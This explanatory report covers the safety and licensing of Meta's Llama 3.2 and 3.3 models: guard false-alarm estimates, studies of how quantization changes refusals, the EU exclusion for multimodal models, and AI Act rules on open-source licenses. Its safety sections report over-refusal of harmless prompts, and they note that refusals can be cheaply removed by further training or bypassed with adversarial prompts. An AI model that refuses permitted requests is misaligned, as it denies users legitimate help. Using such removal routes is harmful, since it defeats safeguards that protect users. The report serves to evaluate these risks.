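Most people don't ask a phone assistant for anything harmful. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the mobile guard would miss eight or nine of them and block about 830 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Nine out of ten blocked prompts would be harmless, and users might well find that intolerable.

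These are rough estimates. The published scores are for judging replies, so the example assumes the guard judges prompts equally well. Everyday requests are probably easier to recognize as harmless than safety test items, which would mean fewer false alarms. People trying to get past the guard would cause more misses.

### What independent tests found

How much the guard has to catch depends on how often the model itself refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on 400 adversarial prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. At full precision, the model complied at least partly with 180 of them (45.0%). It also fully or partly refused 43 of 250 harmless XSTest prompts (17.2%). Both rates are high for a public product, although some of the adversarial prompts were mild and a language model judged the responses.

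A 4-bit version of the same model complied with only 139 of the 400 adversarial prompts (34.8%). But it also refused more harmless requests phrased like the adversarial ones (15.2% of 210, up from 9.5%), so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. An 8-bit version showed no clear change on the adversarial prompts.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared compressed versions of six models with the originals on refusal of harmful requests and text quality, and found much larger changes in the opposite direction. AWQ (4 bits), GPTQ (4 bits) and Q3_K_S (about 3 bits) are common quantization methods.

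| Model and method | Change in refusals (points) | Change in text quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | −13.6 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | −20.9 | 0.0 |

The reported changes are all multiples of 1/220, as they would be if each version had answered 220 prompts. A second language model relabeled 11,470 answers from across the study, and none of these results changed category. The 1B results are still strange, because compression doesn't normally improve a model's text by eight points. Something besides rounding may have differed between the versions, such as how the software formatted the prompts.

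The two studies used different prompts and software, so their results for the 3B model don't directly contradict each other. Both found little change in refusals with another common 4-bit method, Q4_K_M. In both, the usual quality checks for compressed models didn't reveal changes in refusals, so each compressed version needs its own safety test.

That matters for the phone assistant because Meta made the SpinQuant versions partly with GPTQ, the method that produced the largest drop in Kadadekar's results. Neither study tested Meta's own quantized models. SpinQuant adds steps meant to reduce the damage from rounding and may preserve refusals well, but Meta has published no figures showing whether it does.

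The same question applies to Llama 3.3 70B. In its card, Meta explains how to load the model at 8 or 4 bits but doesn't advise developers to test refusals again afterward. Kadadekar cautions against applying results from small models to 70B ones, so a developer who follows Meta's instructions has to measure the effect on refusals.

### The argument over removable safeguards

Meta justifies leaving so much to developers by saying that they know their users. In its July 2024 post, Meta says developers have told it that safety tools work best when they can tailor them to the application. This is a good argument for ordinary products. A children's tutor should refuse questions that a reference tool for nurses should answer, and no single setting in the model can serve both. A separate filter lets each developer choose which types of harm to block. Meta adds that openness lets outsiders find problems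 and help fix them, and the studies by Kaya and Kadadekar are examples of at least the first.

Anyone can download the weights and run them without Llama Guard, so a safeguard outside the model doesn't stop a person who chooses not to install it. Further training can also cheaply remove the model's own refusals, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter every request and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Meta can't do either once someone has downloaded a copy.

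Meta's division of labor can protect the users of a product whose developer follows the six steps. The risk from someone who wants to do harm depends on how much the model can help once its refusals are gone, and filters don't change that. This limit doesn't excuse the lack of violation and false refusal rates for these models. Developers who want to follow Meta's advice have to decide how much protection to add, and without those rates they must first measure what Meta has presumably measured already.

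## Who in the European Union may use which model

With Llama 3.2, Meta added a clause to its Acceptable Use Policy that withholds license rights to "any multimodal models" from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain such models.

The clause doesn't affect Llama 3.2 1B and 3B or Llama 3.3 70B, because they handle only text. Developers in the European Union may use all three on the same terms as anyone else.

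### Where the clause sits

The exclusion is easy to miss because it is in the use policy rather than the license itself. Section 1(a) of the Community License grants a "worldwide", royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. Section 1(b)(iv) requires users to follow the use policy and makes it part of the contract. The exclusion comes near the end of the policy, after the long list of forbidden uses, and removes the Section 1(a) rights for the people and companies it covers.

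The two texts are compatible, because "worldwide" most naturally describes where a licensee may use the models, while the clause limits who becomes a licensee. A court would probably let the specific exclusion override the general grant. Still, a use policy is an odd place for the exclusion, since the rest of the policy is about what licensees may do.

The license refers to the policy by its web address, where Meta keeps the "most recent copy". Neither text makes clear whether a later version binds a company that accepted an earlier one, so companies should keep a dated copy of the version they accept.

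The license's other conditions apply inside and outside the EU. Anyone who distributes a model, or a product containing one, must include the license and display "Built with Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama version came out needs separate permission from Meta to use that version. Developers may use Llama's output to train other models, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta dropped its mention of this use from the Llama 3.2 card, but the license still permits it.

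### Six cases

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* answers some questions that the clause leaves to interpretation. The table combines those answers with the wording of the clause.

| Case | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Berlin company ships an app with Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | The model is text-only |
| The same company fine-tunes Llama 3.2 11B Vision | No | The model is multimodal and the company is based in the EU |
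| Its staff use an American product built on 11B Vision | Yes | They are end users |
| The company runs Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | The model is text-only |
| A Norwegian company fine-tunes 11B Vision | Yes, on the wording | Norway is outside the EU |
| A US company with an EU subsidiary fine-tunes 11B Vision | Yes, but the subsidiary may not take part | The clause applies to each company separately |

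The clause does not restrict the use of Llama 3.3 in the European Union. Meta repeats it in that model's policy, where it refers to multimodal models "included in Llama 3.3", but there are none. Meta seems to have copied the policy and changed the version number.

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of EU law to three countries outside the Union. Elsewhere in the license, Meta uses "the EEA or Switzerland" to specify which customers contract with its Irish subsidiary. Meta therefore knew the distinction, which is a good reason to read "European Union" literally.

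In the FAQ, Meta allows a company based outside the EU to have developers in its own EU office work on the multimodal models, and to sell the resulting product in the EU. A separate affiliate based in the EU may not take part in development or distribution. So an engineer in Munich employed by the American parent company may fine-tune 11B Vision, but a colleague employed by its German subsidiary may not. The first engineer also may not use the model for personal projects at home.

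Conversely, an American subsidiary of a Berlin company may use the multimodal models, as long as the parent company takes no part in the work.

### What the wording leaves open

Meta doesn't define "end user". Staff who open an American app clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a Berlin company qualifies if it sends images to a copy of 11B Vision on an American host's servers and builds its own app on the answers. The company is a customer of the host, but also a developer with end users of its own. Neither the clause nor the FAQ covers this case.

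It is also unclear whether the clause covers universities and public agencies. It applies to individuals and companies, but the license defines a licensee more broadly, using the phrase "person or entity". A public university may not count as a company, although its researchers are probably individuals domiciled in the EU. Meta invites academic institutions and government agencies to write in if their use is prohibited or doubtful, and decides case by case.

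A company that wants image input could also try adding it to Llama 3.2 3B. The license defines "Llama 3.2" as the models and software that Meta distributes, so a multimodal model that the company makes itself seems to fall outside the clause. The exclusion still applies to a company that uses 11B Vision only for text, because the clause depends on the model and not on its use.

### The other changes to the use policy

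Meta made several other changes to the Llama 3.1 policy for Llama 3.2 and kept them for Llama 3.3. Unlike the EU clause, these changes apply to the text-only models everywhere.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 and 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No specific rule | Users may not intentionally circumvent or remove them, or enable functions that Meta disabled |
| Weapons | Refers to US arms-traffic regulations | Adds US laws on biological and chemical weapons |
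| Third-party tools | No specific rule | Users may not interact with tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes, or present their output as Meta's or Llama's |
| Private information | Users need the "rights and consents" that the law requires | Users need "the right" under the law; identity joins health and demographic information |

The ban on removing safety measures is the most significant addition for these models, since further training can cheaply remove their refusals. It lets Meta take contractual action against someone who publishes a version without them, but it won't stop an attacker who ignores the license. The ban has no exception for research, so read literally, it forbids tests with adversarial prompts, such as Kaya's. Meta probably didn't intend this, since it tells developers to test their applications, but an explicit exemption for safety testing would have made that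 clear.

The new privacy wording fits European law somewhat better, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The mention of identity may reflect the release of the vision models, which a user could ask to name a person in a photograph.

The policy has also barred the use of Llama to operate critical infrastructure since at least Llama 3.1. Meta's FAQ explains that this applies even to operators registered under Germany's information security law. A Berlin electricity company could use Llama 3.2 3B to answer customers' questions, but not to manage the grid.

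### Meta's reason and the dispute behind it

Meta's FAQ has four questions about the EU restriction, but none about the reason for it. Meta had given a reason in July 2024, two months before the clause appeared, when it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal model in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios, Meta's concern was the GDPR, not the EU's new AI Act.

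Meta was then in a dispute over training data. It had told European users that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. In June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent. Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It argued that without such data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. Max Schrems of noyb replied that Meta could train on the posts of people who agreed but had chosen not to.

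The GDPR explains the clause only in part. It covers personal data in text as well as in images, yet Meta licensed its text models to European companies throughout the dispute. It also applies in Norway, which the clause doesn't cover. American companies may sell products built on the multimodal models in the EU, so the exclusion does little to protect the Europeans whose posts were at issue. Meta may have seen photographs of people as a greater legal risk than text. The clause also put pressure on regulators by denying European companies models that their American competitors could use. Meta's public statements don't establish how much each of these mattered.

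Meta kept the exclusion after ending its pause in training. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on Europeans' public posts, and in May a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to block the training. A version of Meta's FAQ that lists a model from August 2026 still applied the exclusion to Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

### From Llama 4 to Muse

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with the same clause, which appears in the copy of the license in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licenses. The clause had a much larger effect this time because both Llama 4 models were multimodal, so European companies were shut out of the whole release. Llama 3.3 70B remained the newest Llama model they could license for their own development.

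Meta then moved to a new family of models called Muse. It kept the first one, Muse Spark, proprietary, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July 2026 Meta dropped the EU ban on multimodal use and the limit of 700 million users from the terms of its hosted service, according to ConductAtlas' record of changes to those terms, *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). In the same week it put an image model, Muse Image, on the EU market, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Neither step gave anyone in the EU the right to download and modify the older multimodal Llama models.

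The larger change came on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30B model that accepts text and images. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced its release under Apache 2.0, an open-source license with no regional exclusion, limit on users or use policy. The Berlin company may therefore fine-tune Muse Glimmer on photographs, although it still has no license for the older and weaker 11B Vision.

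The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called the new license a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, also welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions. Brock added that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data and other components.

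A developer who switches to Muse Glimmer also gets a more informative safety section. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed versions, rates the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower. It labels this rating "inferred", because the inference rests on Muse Glimmer being broadly weaker than an earlier model with the same rating. Meta made the same argument for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, but for chemical and biological risks the new card reports Muse Glimmer's own test scores. It also reports a failure rate of 28.4% on a test of attacks against AI agents, compared with 25.6% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4.

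### Whether the AI Act treats these licenses as open source

Meta has often called Llama open source, but its FAQ entry on whether Llama is open source describes "a bespoke commercial license". The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not recognize the Llama 3.3 license.

The open-source label affects a developer's duties under the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the models. The Act waives both duties for a model under a free and open-source license, but the developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

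In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission listed terms that disqualify a license, including restrictions that depend on the number of users. Llama's limit of 700 million users is such a restriction, so the licenses for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 don't qualify, even for the text-only models. The Commission does accept narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. The EU clause would be hard to defend as a restriction of this kind because it excludes companies by location.

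The waiver also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption stops where frontier models start. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. This gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵. An open-source license would have spared Meta some work for Llama 3.3, but not for Llama 3.1 405B.

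Failure on this test doesn't affect the Berlin company's right to use the text models. The company may benefit, because Meta owes it more information about them. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to meet these duties for models already on the market in August 2025.

Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes all distribution and use of a model in the EU, a company that brings the model in as part of its own product takes on the developer's duties. Meta's clause probably doesn't have that effect, because Meta expressly allows foreign companies to sell products containing its multimodal models to Europeans.

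The same questions apply to Muse Spark Open, a much larger multimodal model that Meta released for download in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new license with "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free. If the others have to pay or ask permission, the license probably fails the Commission's test too. The announcement doesn't mention the EU, so a European company should check both the license and any policy it incorporates before building on the model.
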